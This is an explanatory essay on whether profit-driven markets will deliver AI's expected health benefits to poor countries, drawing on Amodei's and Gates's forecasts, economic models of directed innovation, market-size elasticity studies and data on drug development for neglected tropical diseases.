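# Will markets bring AI's health benefits to poor populations without deliberate intervention?

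## What health benefits is AI expected to bring, and what would count as markets delivering them?

Laboratories have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to search for new drugs, and clinics have begun using it to help staff spot patients in danger. AI developers expect much larger gains within years. Most of the people who could pay well for those gains live in rich countries, but much of the world's preventable death occurs in low- and middle-income countries. At a meeting in Rwanda in July 2026, Bill Gates, chair of the Gates Foundation, described the scale of the problem: more than 300,000 women die each year from complications of pregnancy and childbirth, and nearly five million children die before the age of five, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Whether AI will prevent many such deaths depends partly on what it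 can do and partly on who has a reason to apply it in poorer countries.

### A forecast and a warning

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that such systems would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. He also thinks 5 to 10 years is a reasonable time for "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries.

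Amodei's timeline for reaching 50% starts only once powerful AI exists. He says reaching it would take a "huge effort" in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, with help from AI developers and policymakers, and warns that success is not guaranteed. He is less confident that AI can reduce poverty and inequality than that it can invent things, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments are human obstacles that more intelligence may not remove. He offers the 50% as a guess, without a calculation, and does not specify whether it means half of the new products, half of the patients or half of the healthy years gained, which would be quite different outcomes.

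Gates issued his warning in September 2026 in the *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), the Gates Foundation's annual review of progress on the United Nations development goals. He writes that the foundation exists partly because of "a basic market failure" in which those who most need new products tend to have little say in what inventors and investors pursue. He thinks AI poses the same problem at greater speed. "Left to the market alone, the most capable tools will be built ..." for those most able to pay, he writes in a passage quoted in allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026).

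Gates's conditions for a better outcome are more practical than Amodei's. AI tools have to work in every language people speak, but more than 90% of the training data for early large language models came from English sources. Developers have to build the tools with data and expertise from the places that will use them. Health workers need training and affordable access, which Gates expects technology companies, governments and philanthropists to provide together. The Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years alongside the report. Its *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) adds that decisions in the next 12 to 18 months could settle who benefits. It doesn't explain the basis for that window, so the figure is best read as a call to act quickly.

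Amodei and Gates disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei forecasts what could happen if many people try hard, while Gates describes what happens without that effort. Amodei does not claim that markets alone would deliver his 50%. In a later essay, he credited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV/AIDS, with saving tens of millions of lives, as reported in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*.

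Amodei and Gates do differ on what would happen without deliberate intervention. Amodei holds that medicines, once developed, generally come into use, and he points out that the market spread mobile phones quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without philanthropy. Gates told the Rwandan meeting that if things take their normal course AI "will be in the rich countries", because of the profit motive, the location of data centres and what customers can pay. Each has a stake in his view: Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and Gates chairs a foundation whose work is intervention. Neither estimates how much of the 50% would come about without the huge effort.

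### Three kinds of benefit

The most dramatic benefits expected from AI are new medicines and vaccines. Amodei's 2024 list includes the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, effective cures for most genetic disease and the prevention of Alzheimer's. In a November 2026 video for investors, ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, he said that in less than ten years cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness might no longer be major unsolved problems for medicine (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, 2026). All four have many patients in rich countries. People in poor countries suffer from them too, and would benefit from a cure if it reached them. Malaria, for which the 2024 essay envisaged a vaccine that people need only once, is different because few of its victims live in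 rich countries.

AI tools that patients or health workers use directly are closer to being available. Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda, who visits homes and must decide, often with no test or doctor within reach, whether a fever is safe to treat there or a child is in danger. He imagines a phone that could help her recognise a dangerous pattern and know when to refer a patient. Some such tools already exist. In the Gates Foundation's annual report for 2025, its chief executive, Mark Suzman, recounts seeing staff at a Kenyan maternity hospital use AI to triage high-risk patients. A hospital in Lagos has demonstrated an AI-powered sensor that tracks contractions and the condition of the fetus during labour. Patients could get more modest, and perhaps more common, help with understanding a test result or a complicated schedule of pills.

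Better-run health programmes, such as vaccination campaigns and clinic networks, are the least publicised of AI's expected health benefits. AI could forecast which medicines will run out, model how an epidemic will spread, or plan deliveries. Yet Amodei calls the distribution of health interventions the area where he is perhaps most optimistic, and Gates said in Rwanda that AI's greatest impact would come from improving the delivery of care. These gains are limited, however, because AI cannot improve a programme that has no budget. Suzman says in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

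### Never invented, or never arriving

A poor patient can go without a treatment because nobody has invented it, or because it exists and does not reach them. The first problem requires research, while the second may require staff, roads, electricity, trust or lower prices. The nonprofit Windfall Trust argues that if AI could do nearly every economically relevant task, creating new capabilities for poorer countries would matter less and guaranteeing them access would matter more. Someone would still need a reason to apply the technology to those countries' problems. The research organisation Rethink Priorities adds that AI's effect on these countries depends on what holds them back as well as on what AI can do.

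A made-up example shows how ordinary commercial decisions cause both failures. Suppose river fever strikes one million people in a country where the average income is $2,000 a year, and city fever strikes 100,000 people in a country where it is $75,000. (The incomes are roughly the figures Amodei cites for output per person in sub-Saharan Africa and the United States; the rest is invented.) Without treatment, each patient loses ten years of healthy life. Each would pay at most 2% of a year's income for a cure, or $40 for a river fever patient and $1,500 for a city fever patient. Economists call that maximum a buyer's willingness to pay, and it depends on income as well as need.

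Health economists measure need in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The count adds years lost to early death to years of illness weighted by severity, so ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 make two DALYs. River fever causes ten million DALYs and city fever one million, but a firm could earn at most $40 million from a river fever cure, against $150 million from a city fever cure. If either cure costs $100 million to develop, a profit-seeking firm will develop the one for city fever. The invention failure is that such firms won't develop the river fever cure, even though the need for it is ten times as great.

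Now suppose the cure for city fever exists, and the disease also afflicts a million people in the poor country. Each further treatment costs $5 to make. This is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more dose, test or AI consultation once the product exists. A firm that must charge everyone the same price earns $149.5 million above its production costs by charging $1,500, but only $38.5 million by charging $40. So it charges $1,500, and the million people in the poor country go without treatment, even though each would pay $40, eight times the marginal cost.

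The firm would do better still by charging $1,500 in the rich country and $40 in the poor one, which would add $35 million to its profit. This is the main reason to think that companies seeking profit might bring a medicine to poor countries without outside help. But traders may buy at $40 and resell in the rich country, or the rich country's government may demand the lower price for itself. Registering the product, training staff and keeping doses cold on the way to rural clinics may cost more than $35 million. The poorest would still go without, because $40 is what a patient on the average income would pay.

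Each additional AI consultation needs a little computing power and no factory, so its marginal cost may be very low. But the patient or health worker still needs a device and a connection, and 2.2 billion people remain offline, according to the United Nations Development Programme's paper *Where the AI arc bends* (2026).

### Patents, market failure and who pays

If rivals could freely copy the city fever cure, they would sell it for little more than $5. That would help patients, but no firm that foresaw it would spend $100 million on the research. The usual solution is a patent, which gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention for a limited term, normally twenty years from filing. Society accepts high prices during that term in exchange for research that might not otherwise happen. Patients who can afford the high price pay for the research. The rest wait until the patent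 ends, when other manufacturers can enter and competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost.

Economists use "market failure" more narrowly than Gates does. To them, a market fails when it doesn't provide something that people would pay more for than it costs. City fever is a clear case, because a million patients would pay $40 for a $5 treatment and do not get it. River fever doesn't meet this definition, because its sufferers would pay a total of $40 million for a cure that costs $105 million to develop and supply. At about $10 per DALY, the cure would still be a very cheap way to buy healthy life. The distinction matters because better pricing arrangements can correct the failure over city fever, whereas river fever needs either somebody else's money or much cheaper research. If AI cut the cost of development from $100 million to $30 million, a river fever cure would make a small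 profit without a donor.

Outside funding can take two forms. Push funding, such as a grant to a university laboratory, pays for research as it is done, whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding pays only when a wanted product exists or is used. Sales of the river fever cure would leave $35 million after production costs, $65 million less than the research costs. A donor could give the $65 million as a grant, or could promise to pay the firm $65 on top of the price of each of the first million treatments. If the science fails, the donor loses the grant, whereas under the promise the firm bears that risk and wants a reward for it. If the project has an even chance of failing, the promise has to rise to $165 per treatment for the firm to expect to break even. An advance market commitment is a form of pull funding in which donors bind themselves to subsidise purchases of a specified future product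 in return for a capped price.

### A test for markets

There has never been much of a pure market in medicines, so we cannot observe how one would distribute them. Governments grant patents and fund much of the basic science that drug companies build on, and aid agencies buy many of the medicines that poor people receive. Child mortality gives some idea of how much this aid may matter. Fortune (2026) reported that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century, and that Gates blamed reduced support from rich countries. A single year's rise cannot establish the cause, but if aid cuts explain even part of it, then the earlier decline was partly due to aid and cannot all be credited to markets.

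Amodei's precedents have the same problem. Phones did spread commercially, but the health successes he cites, the eradication of smallpox and the near-eradication of polio and guinea worm, came from what he calls top-down campaigns. These successes are evidence that deliberate intervention works, but they provide little evidence about what would have happened without the campaigns. Deliberate intervention here means spending, rules or commitments by governments, donors or companies that aim at research or access beyond what expected profit would bring about.

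A workable test is therefore whether expected profit would be enough to get the benefit produced and delivered to poor populations within about ten years of its reaching rich countries. The test assumes present patent law and excludes spending or rules aimed at those populations.

This test treats patents and general public research as part of the existing market, since rich countries maintain them for their own reasons. Grants for malaria research and donors' purchases of vaccines count as intervention. So does a health ministry's purchase of medicines for free clinics, even if the seller makes a profit. Lower prices in poor countries count as market delivery when a company chooses them because they are profitable, but as intervention when it gives up profit to offer them.

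Ten years is lenient compared with Amodei's timetable. His period starts when powerful AI arrives, whereas this one starts when a product reaches patients in rich countries, so a drug that appears seven years into his period would have until year seventeen. The limit is still demanding for patented medicines. Clinical trials use up part of the twenty-year patent term, but the remaining years of protected sales may well exceed ten, so a medicine that becomes affordable only when copies appear could miss the deadline. For a disease like river fever, which has no patients in rich countries, the ten years never start, and the test is whether profit would produce a treatment at all.

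To count as delivering AI's health benefits, markets have to supply products that work where poor people are treated, as well as putting them on sale in the capital. The UNDP warns that for many countries the danger is "inclusion on unequal terms", in which AI arrives inside ordinary software with the languages, data and assumptions of the places where it was built. A diagnostic tool delivers little if a nurse cannot use it in her patients' language. Economists call this inappropriate technology, meaning technology that is designed for rich countries' conditions and is less useful in poor ones.

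The test does not suit better-run programmes well. Governments or donors usually buy the software for them, so most of these programmes fail the test almost by definition, however good the software is. A more useful question is whether companies will build and sell the tools once public money is available.

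## Why does profit steer research toward the diseases of richer people?

In the river fever example, a firm decided whether to pursue a single drug. Real companies choose among many possible projects, and a body of economic theory called directed technical change describes how profit directs inventive effort among them. The theory goes back at least to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input to production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed much of the modern version, in which inventors compare the profits that different kinds of technology would earn and work on the most profitable.

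### Market size and price

Acemoglu (2002) describes two forces in *Directed Technical Change*. The market size effect draws invention toward whatever is plentiful, because an inventor can sell the same idea more times. The price effect draws it toward whatever is scarce, because scarce things fetch high prices. The market size effect dominates when people can easily substitute one thing for another; otherwise, the price effect does.

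*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) collects historical examples of both effects from other economists' work. After the Dust Bowl ruined much of the soil of the American Midwest, agricultural inventors turned toward the crops that had suffered most, as the price effect would predict. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut Britain off from Southern cotton, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle well. Inventors now had a much larger market for machines that suited Indian cotton, and a burst of new spinning inventions followed. There was no similar burst in weaving.

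The price effect can fail to draw research to neglected diseases, even when no treatment exists, because scarcity can raise a price only as far as buyers can pay. The river fever patients would each pay at most $40 for a cure, however scarce it was.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, build this limit into a model of drug research. Each person in the model needs one type of drug and spends a fixed share of income on it, so the market for a drug is that share of the combined income of everyone who needs it. A thousand patients with $50,000 a year make up the same size market as 50,000 patients with $1,000 a year. The firm with the best drug for a disease earns profits until a rival invents a better one, and firms enter research as long as a dollar spent brings in at least a dollar of expected profit. New drugs therefore arrive faster in larger markets. If a market is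 too small to cover the cost of tying up money in research, firms do no research for it.

In the model, drug research also depends on the state of the science, because a dollar of research may yield more for one disease than for another. If those differences were large enough, they would explain most of the pattern of drug research, and market size would explain little. Acemoglu and Linn treat whether this is so as an empirical question.

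### Where profit and need part ways

Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, for which Acemoglu could find no well-established evidence of effectiveness. Inventors respond to this kind of spending. Acemoglu argues that it leads them toward products with high markups, meaning prices far above marginal cost, and away from products that also benefit people other than the buyer.

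His medical example is prevention. Using published evaluations of 71 medical technologies, he calculates that preventive ones produce about 60% more healthy life per dollar than those used after a disease has set in. Yet he estimates that companies selling curative products charge about 170% more than marginal cost, compared with 46% for companies selling preventive ones. He calls the markup figures only suggestive, because company accounts do not separate their lines of business. But if they are roughly right, firms have more reason to invent cures even when prevention would do more good.

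Acemoglu also names inequality as a reason why the market may steer research in the wrong direction, but he leaves it out of his estimates and concentrates on markups and side effects, which are easier to measure. For poor patients, inequality is probably the larger problem. Even if every firm competed fairly and every price reflected its true cost, demand would still reflect each patient's health needs in proportion to the patient's money, as it did with river fever.

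### A small model of research spending

A few lines of algebra show how strong this tilt could be and what AI would do to it. Suppose a firm spends s on research into a disease over a decade and gets k·s^a new drugs. The number k measures how productive research is. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and captures diminishing returns, as the most promising ideas run out. If a is 0.5, for instance, the firm must spend four times as much to get twice as many drugs. Each new drug is worth V to the firm, before the cost of research, so its profit from the disease is

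V·k·s^a − s

The firm keeps spending until the last dollar of research brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when a·k·V·s^(a−1) = 1. Solving for s gives

s = (a·k·V)^(1/(1−a))

Putting this back into k·s^a gives the number of drugs, n:

n = k^(1/(1−a)) · (a·V)^(a/(1−a))

The exponent on V, a/(1−a), is an elasticity, here the percentage rise in the number of drugs when their value rises by 1%. If a is 0.5, the elasticity is 1, so doubling the value of a drug doubles the number of drugs. If returns diminish faster and a is about 0.19, the elasticity is only 0.23.

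Suppose each new drug is worth $1 billion for one disease and $10 million for another, and a is 0.5. If the firm invents ten drugs a decade for the richer market, it invents one per century for the poorer one. If AI then doubles k for both diseases, the same spending yields twice as many drugs. Research also becomes more profitable, so the firm spends four times as much, which doubles the number of drugs again. The firm now invents 40 drugs a decade for the richer market and one every 25 years for the poorer one.

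Patients with either disease are better off, but the ratio between them is still 100 to 1. When we divide one disease's number of drugs by the other's, k cancels out and leaves

n₁/n₂ = (V₁/V₂)^(a/(1−a))

A general rise in research productivity like the one Amodei forecasts would therefore bring more treatments for everybody without shifting the balance toward the poor. The absolute gap would grow from about 10 drugs a decade to about 40.

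The ratio would change if AI raised k by different amounts for different diseases. AI systems learn from data, so if researchers have better data on the diseases of rich countries, k may rise most where V is already high. The ratio could also narrow. In the model, every new drug is worth the same however many exist, but a disease that AI has cured offers little profit to the next inventor. If AI used up the best opportunities in rich markets, firms might turn to poorer ones sooner than the model implies.

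### Measuring the pull of the market

The elasticity is hard to estimate because large sales and many inventions tend to go together even where the inventions caused the sales. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using a change that drug companies didn't control, the ageing of the American baby boom generation.

Researchers sorted US drugs into 33 categories and used a survey of about 28,000 people a year to find how much each age group spent on each category. They held those spending habits fixed and estimated how each category's potential market changed between 1970 and 2000 as the size and income of the age groups changed. This kept successful new drugs from inflating the estimates. They then compared the estimates with drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration. As the baby boomers aged, new drugs shifted away from the categories young people used and toward those the middle-aged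 used.

A 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs was associated with 3.8% more new non-generic drugs and 3.5% more drugs containing an active ingredient new to the United States. When demographic change enlarged a potential market by 1%, actual use of drugs in that category grew by about 4%, according to a separate survey of doctors. Dividing the growth in new drugs by the growth in use gives an elasticity of around 0.9, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual use.

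The result held up when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding and for the years of life that Americans lost to each group of diseases. The second check suggests that firms were responding to money as well as to medical need. But the result loses statistical significance when antibiotics are left out. For the broader group of new drugs, it also loses significance when small categories count as much as large ones.

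Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied changes in policy rather than in population. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that shielded makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the US government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for flu shots. Officials wanted more people to use existing vaccines, but the changes also made new vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable. Finkelstein compared these six with 26 others that the policies did not affect.

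Before the policies, companies began about 0.5 new vaccine trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added about 1.2 a year. Companies spent about six cents more a year on research and development for each extra dollar of yearly revenue they could expect. Approvals of new vaccines also rose, but only after a policy had been in force for at least seven years, about the time a vaccine takes to go from its first human trial to approval.

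Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patents. Her data on those early stages were poorer, so she may have missed an increase, but the pattern suggests that higher rewards mostly led firms to move existing vaccine candidates into human trials. All six diseases already had vaccines, and she judged that for most of them the extra research was wasteful, since firms were competing for a market that older products served. New research would do more good for a disease with no vaccine, but there may be fewer candidates that more money could move into trials.

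A later paper, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), reports a much lower elasticity of 0.23. Dubois and colleagues counted drugs with new active ingredients in each class of disease. They measured market size as the amount that patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend during the life of the patent, as an earlier version of the paper describes it. On average, each additional new drug required $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They consider this plausible because accounting studies put the cost of inventing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, and making and distributing drugs absorbs nearly half of the revenue.

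The difference between 1 and 0.23 matters a great deal when markets differ in size as much as those of rich and poor countries do. The table shows how many drugs a larger market would attract for every drug a smaller one attracts.

| Size of larger market relative to smaller | Drugs if elasticity is 1 | Drugs if elasticity is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 100 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 4.9 |

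With the lower figure, a market 100 times larger gets only about three times as many drugs. That gap looks less fair when the disease with the smaller market does more harm. If that disease causes ten times as many DALYs, as river fever did, the disease with the larger market gets 29 times as many drugs for each year of healthy life lost.

A lower elasticity implies that markets neglect the poor less severely, but also that each dollar of pull funding achieves less. Doubling the reward for treating a neglected disease would double the number of drugs if the elasticity were 1, but would add only 17% if it were 0.23.

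### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference may be statistical noise. Acemoglu and Linn got an elasticity near 1 by dividing one uncertain number by another. They estimated the growth in actual use at 4%, but it could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 7%. At 7%, the elasticity would fall to about 0.5.

Acemoglu and Linn also measured how research moves between categories. If the market for heart drugs grows while the market for acne drugs shrinks, firms can shift scientists from one to the other without hiring anybody. When all markets grow together, firms need more scientists and more good ideas, and both may be hard to find. Acemoglu and Linn therefore warn that total research could respond quite differently from the way research is divided among categories. When they stopped adjusting for changes common to all categories, the response of new drugs to the potential market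 fell from 3.8% to 0.2%, although other changes over those 30 years may account for some of the drop. The division among categories is more relevant to whether the diseases of richer people crowd out those of poorer people, but the total also matters to a donor who wants to pay for additional research.

Drugs may also have become harder to invent. Dubois and colleagues point out that one would expect an elasticity below 1 if regulators demand more costly evidence and the industry has already picked its "low-hanging fruit". In the small model, this means a lower a, so returns diminish faster. AI might reverse some of that by finding promising molecules that people have missed. If it raised a as well as k, firms would respond more strongly to market size, and the ratio between the diseases of rich and poor people would grow.

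### Very small markets

None of these estimates comes from markets as small as those for many diseases of the poor. Acemoglu and Linn's categories had average sales of about $3.9 billion a year at the end of the 1990s and excluded drugs for rare diseases. An elasticity measured among large markets describes what happens when a large market becomes somewhat larger, and applying it to tiny markets gives strange results. With a constant elasticity of 0.23, a market 10,000 times smaller than another would still attract about 12% as many drugs.

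The small model shares this weakness. In it, the average research cost of a drug is always a times V, so the firm develops its $10 million drug for only $5 million, which is impossible if the trials alone cost far more. If V is below some threshold, which depends on the cost of developing a single drug, firms will invent nothing. So 0.23 is a poor guide to neglected diseases, and it probably understates how badly the market serves them.

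Lichtenberg (2005) tested this more directly by comparing new medicines with the burden of disease in three analyses. In all three, companies produced more drugs for diseases that caused a greater burden in developed countries, but there was no such relationship for developing countries. Lichtenberg thought the most plausible explanation was weak or absent incentives. The difference was smaller for medical innovations other than drugs.

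Research publications show a similar gap, with some improvement. Acemoglu reports from joint work that medical research worldwide responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, a broader analysis of 204 countries and territories, found that research has become more than twice as responsive to domestic disease burden since 1990. But researchers still give too little attention to conditions of mothers and newborns, malnutrition and many infectious diseases. Governments and charities often fund the research behind these publications, so it is weaker evidence of what profit alone would do than Lichtenberg's counts of drugs.

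### Technology designed for somewhere else

Research aimed at rich markets may also produce technology that is poorly suited to poorer countries. In 2001 Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled this problem for industry. Inventors in advanced economies design machines for the workers around them, many of whom are highly educated. Firms in poorer countries have fewer workers with the right skills, so they get less from the same machines even when they have free access to the technology. A medical equivalent would be a scanner donated to a district hospital that has no radiologist.

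Farming provides vivid evidence because economists can see which threats inventors have worked on. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry studied crop pests and pathogens, which differ from place to place. Acemoglu (2022), in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, presents their example of maize genetically modified to produce toxins that each kill only certain types of insect. Inventors had filed 5,007 biotechnology patents aimed at the European maize borer, which threatens crops in the United States and Europe. They had filed five aimed at the maize stalk borer, the main threat in sub-Saharan Africa, and farmers had no effective modified variety against it.

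That pair is an extreme case. On average, a pest or pathogen found in the United States had about 57 patents worldwide, compared with about 11 for one not found there. Among threats confined to a single country, the average was 42 for the United States, 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil. Patents are an imperfect measure, since many have little value, but the imbalance does seem to affect farming. According to Acemoglu's account of the research, farmers in developing countries mostly don't adopt the ill-suited technology, and their productivity stays low. Moscona and Sastry estimate that better-directed research could raise world agricultural output by about 58%. That estimate is less certain than the patent counts because it depends heavily on a model of research that never took place.

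A toxin that kills one borer may be useless against a close relative. The lesson is relevant to health because a drug or vaccine can be just as specific. The parallel is less exact for diagnostic software, because developers can retrain it on new patients if they have the data and a reason to do the work.

Acemoglu has applied the same reasoning to AI. In a 2020 column for Project Syndicate, he called AI a classic example of inappropriate technology, because American and Chinese companies were building it to automate work while poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital. Two years later, he warned in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology* that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". Companies can now use large amounts of data to fit their products ever more closely to their existing customers.

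This argument is stronger for factories than for clinics. Where doctors are scarce, a tool that does some of a doctor's work supplies something the country lacks, and Acemoglu himself names health care as an area where AI could help developing countries. The danger in health is closer to the maize example. Tools may work well for the patients and equipment their makers had in mind, but less well elsewhere.

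As a remedy, he proposes a "Green Revolution for AI", named after the spread of high-yielding crops through Asia and Latin America from the 1950s. That spread, like the smallpox campaign, was a deliberate intervention. American foundations paid for much of it, and researchers and leaders in developing countries did most of the intellectual work. One of the crops, the rice variety IR8, came from a research institute in the Philippines, where scientists crossed Indonesian and Taiwanese plants.

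### Borrowed science and shared diseases

Critics of this view can fairly reply that work on one disease often helps with another. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* traced 337,573 links between research grants and the resulting publications, across four diseases. Most of the links ran from a grant for one disease to a publication about a different one. For example, someone studying how a parasite evades the immune system may draw on work that a cancer charity paid for.

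Accidental discoveries also help. Viagra, for example, came out of research on high blood pressure and angina. But Acemoglu and Linn report that their main result holds even when a large share of research leads to drugs nobody was looking for. In the small model, spillovers raise k for a neglected disease but don't change V. They make a treatment easier to find, but somebody still has to pay for the trials. The publications in the spillover study are an early step toward a treatment. The study's findings also give funders a reason for caution, because if money for a neglected disease often ends up supporting work on other diseases, spending more on that disease may not be enough to match research with need.

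The stronger reply is that rich and poor people often suffer from the same diseases. Poor countries did not need a separate penicillin, for example. Doctors in rich countries first used the antibiotics and sulfa drugs of the 1930s and 1940s, which sharply reduced illness and death as they spread to the rest of the world, according to *The Global Innovation Index 2019* (2019), a report by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

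Those drugs appeared when infections were still a leading cause of death in rich countries, so inventors who served their home markets were also working on the main diseases of the poor. By about 1960, antibiotics and vaccines had largely removed infections as a leading cause of death in rich countries, and later health gains there came mostly from fewer deaths from heart disease. Today the diseases of rich and poor overlap most in conditions such as cancer and heart disease, and least in infections such as malaria.

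Countries that adopt technology late also have an advantage. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, model countries that borrow techniques from the most advanced economies instead of inventing their own. Borrowing is faster than inventing, and it becomes easier the further behind a country falls, so in the long run poor countries' technology improves as fast as everyone else's. But weak schools, scarce credit and ill-suited technology determine how far behind they remain. The model is about firms and national income, but if medicine works similarly, AI's progress against cancer or heart disease would improve health in poor countries too, after a delay that could last as long as those obstacles do. There may be no finished product to borrow for infections that have no paying patients in rich countries.

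## What did markets do about tropical diseases?

Tropical diseases mostly affect people who can pay little, so the medicines developed for them show what happens when need is large and expected revenue is small. Profit was not the only motive for developing these medicines, and *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) traces most of those used today to the needs of colonial powers in the early twentieth century. Once Western interests moved elsewhere, drug companies had little reason to continue because returns were low.

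### Counting new drugs

Trouiller and colleagues searched the medical literature and the databases of American and European regulators for new chemical entities, which are drugs with a previously unmarketed active ingredient. They found 1,393 that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Thirteen were for tropical diseases, including malaria, sleeping sickness, leprosy, dengue and infectious diarrhoea, and three were for tuberculosis. Those 16 drugs made up 1.1% of the total, but these diseases caused 11.4% of the global disease burden, measured in DALYs. If new drugs had been developed in proportion to that burden, about 160 would have been for these diseases.

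| Disease group | Share of DALYs in low- and middle-income countries | New drugs, 1975–99 | New drugs per million DALYs worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical diseases | 10.2% | 13 | 0.10 |
| Tuberculosis | 2.2% | 3 | 0.11 |
| HIV/AIDS | 5.5% | 26 | 0.37 |
| Cancer | 5.2% | 111 | 1.31 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 9.7% | 179 | 1.25 |
| Disorders of the central nervous system | 10.5% | 211 | 1.32 |
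| Non-infectious lung disease | 4.2% | 89 | 1.44 |

The last four groups are common in rich countries, and each had at least twelve times as many new drugs per DALY as the tropical diseases.

The figure of 16 is probably too low. *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, a later study, repeated the count using the same method and found 32 drugs. It also found that five of the original 16 had been approved outside the period. Even 32 is only about a fifth of the number of drugs that the burden of disease would imply.

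A raw count also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a near-copy. Trouiller and colleagues judged that 959 of the 1,393 drugs offered little or no gain over existing treatments, while all 16 drugs for neglected diseases offered a substantial gain. Excluding those 959 drugs raises the neglected diseases' share from 1.1% to 3.7%, which is still only about a third of their share of the disease burden.

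*The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)* (Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues, 2013) examined the next twelve years. It used a broader list of 49 diseases, which left out HIV because it is also common outside low-income countries. Of 850 new products, 37 (4%) were for neglected diseases, but the 850 include vaccines, new uses and new formulations of old drugs, which the earlier study mostly left out. Among new chemical entities alone, the share was 1.2% (four of 336), almost the same as the earlier study's 1.1%. Three of the four were for malaria and one was for diarrhoeal disease. None was for tuberculosis or for any disease on the World Health Organization's (WHO) list of neglected tropical diseases.

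Some of the 37 products are useful even though they contain no new ingredient. A children's version of a malaria tablet, for example, can save lives. Regional makers of generic drugs and public manufacturers registered 30 of the 37, and large private drug companies registered seven. Some products, including two rotavirus vaccines, also had richer customers. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in children everywhere, so the vaccines' makers could expect sales in Europe and the United States.

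More recent figures are less complete. *Innovation in neglected tropical disease drug discovery and development* reports that 66 of the 4,006 products that entered first-stage human trials between 2000 and 2014 were for neglected tropical diseases. That is under 2%, although it leaves out malaria and tuberculosis if the paper followed WHO's list. Business Quest, a Kenyan outlet, reported the most recent total, 183 products for neglected diseases since the 1990s. Research has therefore produced results, but without a matching total for other diseases, it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

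### Who pays for the research

All 16 of the original drugs had some public support during development. Public money still pays for most research on neglected diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which reports the annual G-FINDER survey's results for 2023, put total spending that year at $4.17 billion. Governments and other public bodies provided $2,622 million (63%), philanthropists $929 million (22%) and companies $619 million (15%).

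The two largest funders were the US government, which provided 47% of the world total, and the Gates Foundation, which provided about 18%. Governments of low- and middle-income countries spent $113 million, including $89 million from India. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received about two-thirds of the money, while trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, received none.

The small industry share is weaker evidence of market failure than it looks. G-FINDER's definition of neglect requires the absence of a commercial incentive, according to a summary of an earlier edition on InfoNTD. The survey may therefore leave out companies' spending on products that rich countries would buy anyway. It is a good guide to who pays when commercial incentives are weak, but it doesn't measure how often they are weak.

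Private spending on dengue drugs has risen quickly, which Impact Global Health attributes to climate change making the disease "seem much closer to home". Dengue is still mainly a disease of poorer countries, but companies can now imagine selling to people in richer ones.

PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that funding for neglected-disease research fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. The field depends on two large funders, so it has little protection when either changes its priorities.

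### Eflornithine

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies, almost always kills people who go untreated. In the late 1990s, doctors still treated its late stage, when the parasite has reached the brain, with melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20 (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). One patient who received it in 2003 later said the injection "felt like fire".

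A safer drug, eflornithine, already existed. Scientists had studied it as a possible cancer treatment in the 1970s before others found that it worked against the parasite. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990. It worked only against the form of the disease found in West and Central Africa, but that form causes most cases. Patients needed four infusions a day for two weeks, which was hard to provide in a rural hospital, but the drug could revive patients already in a coma. Its manufacturer stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit.

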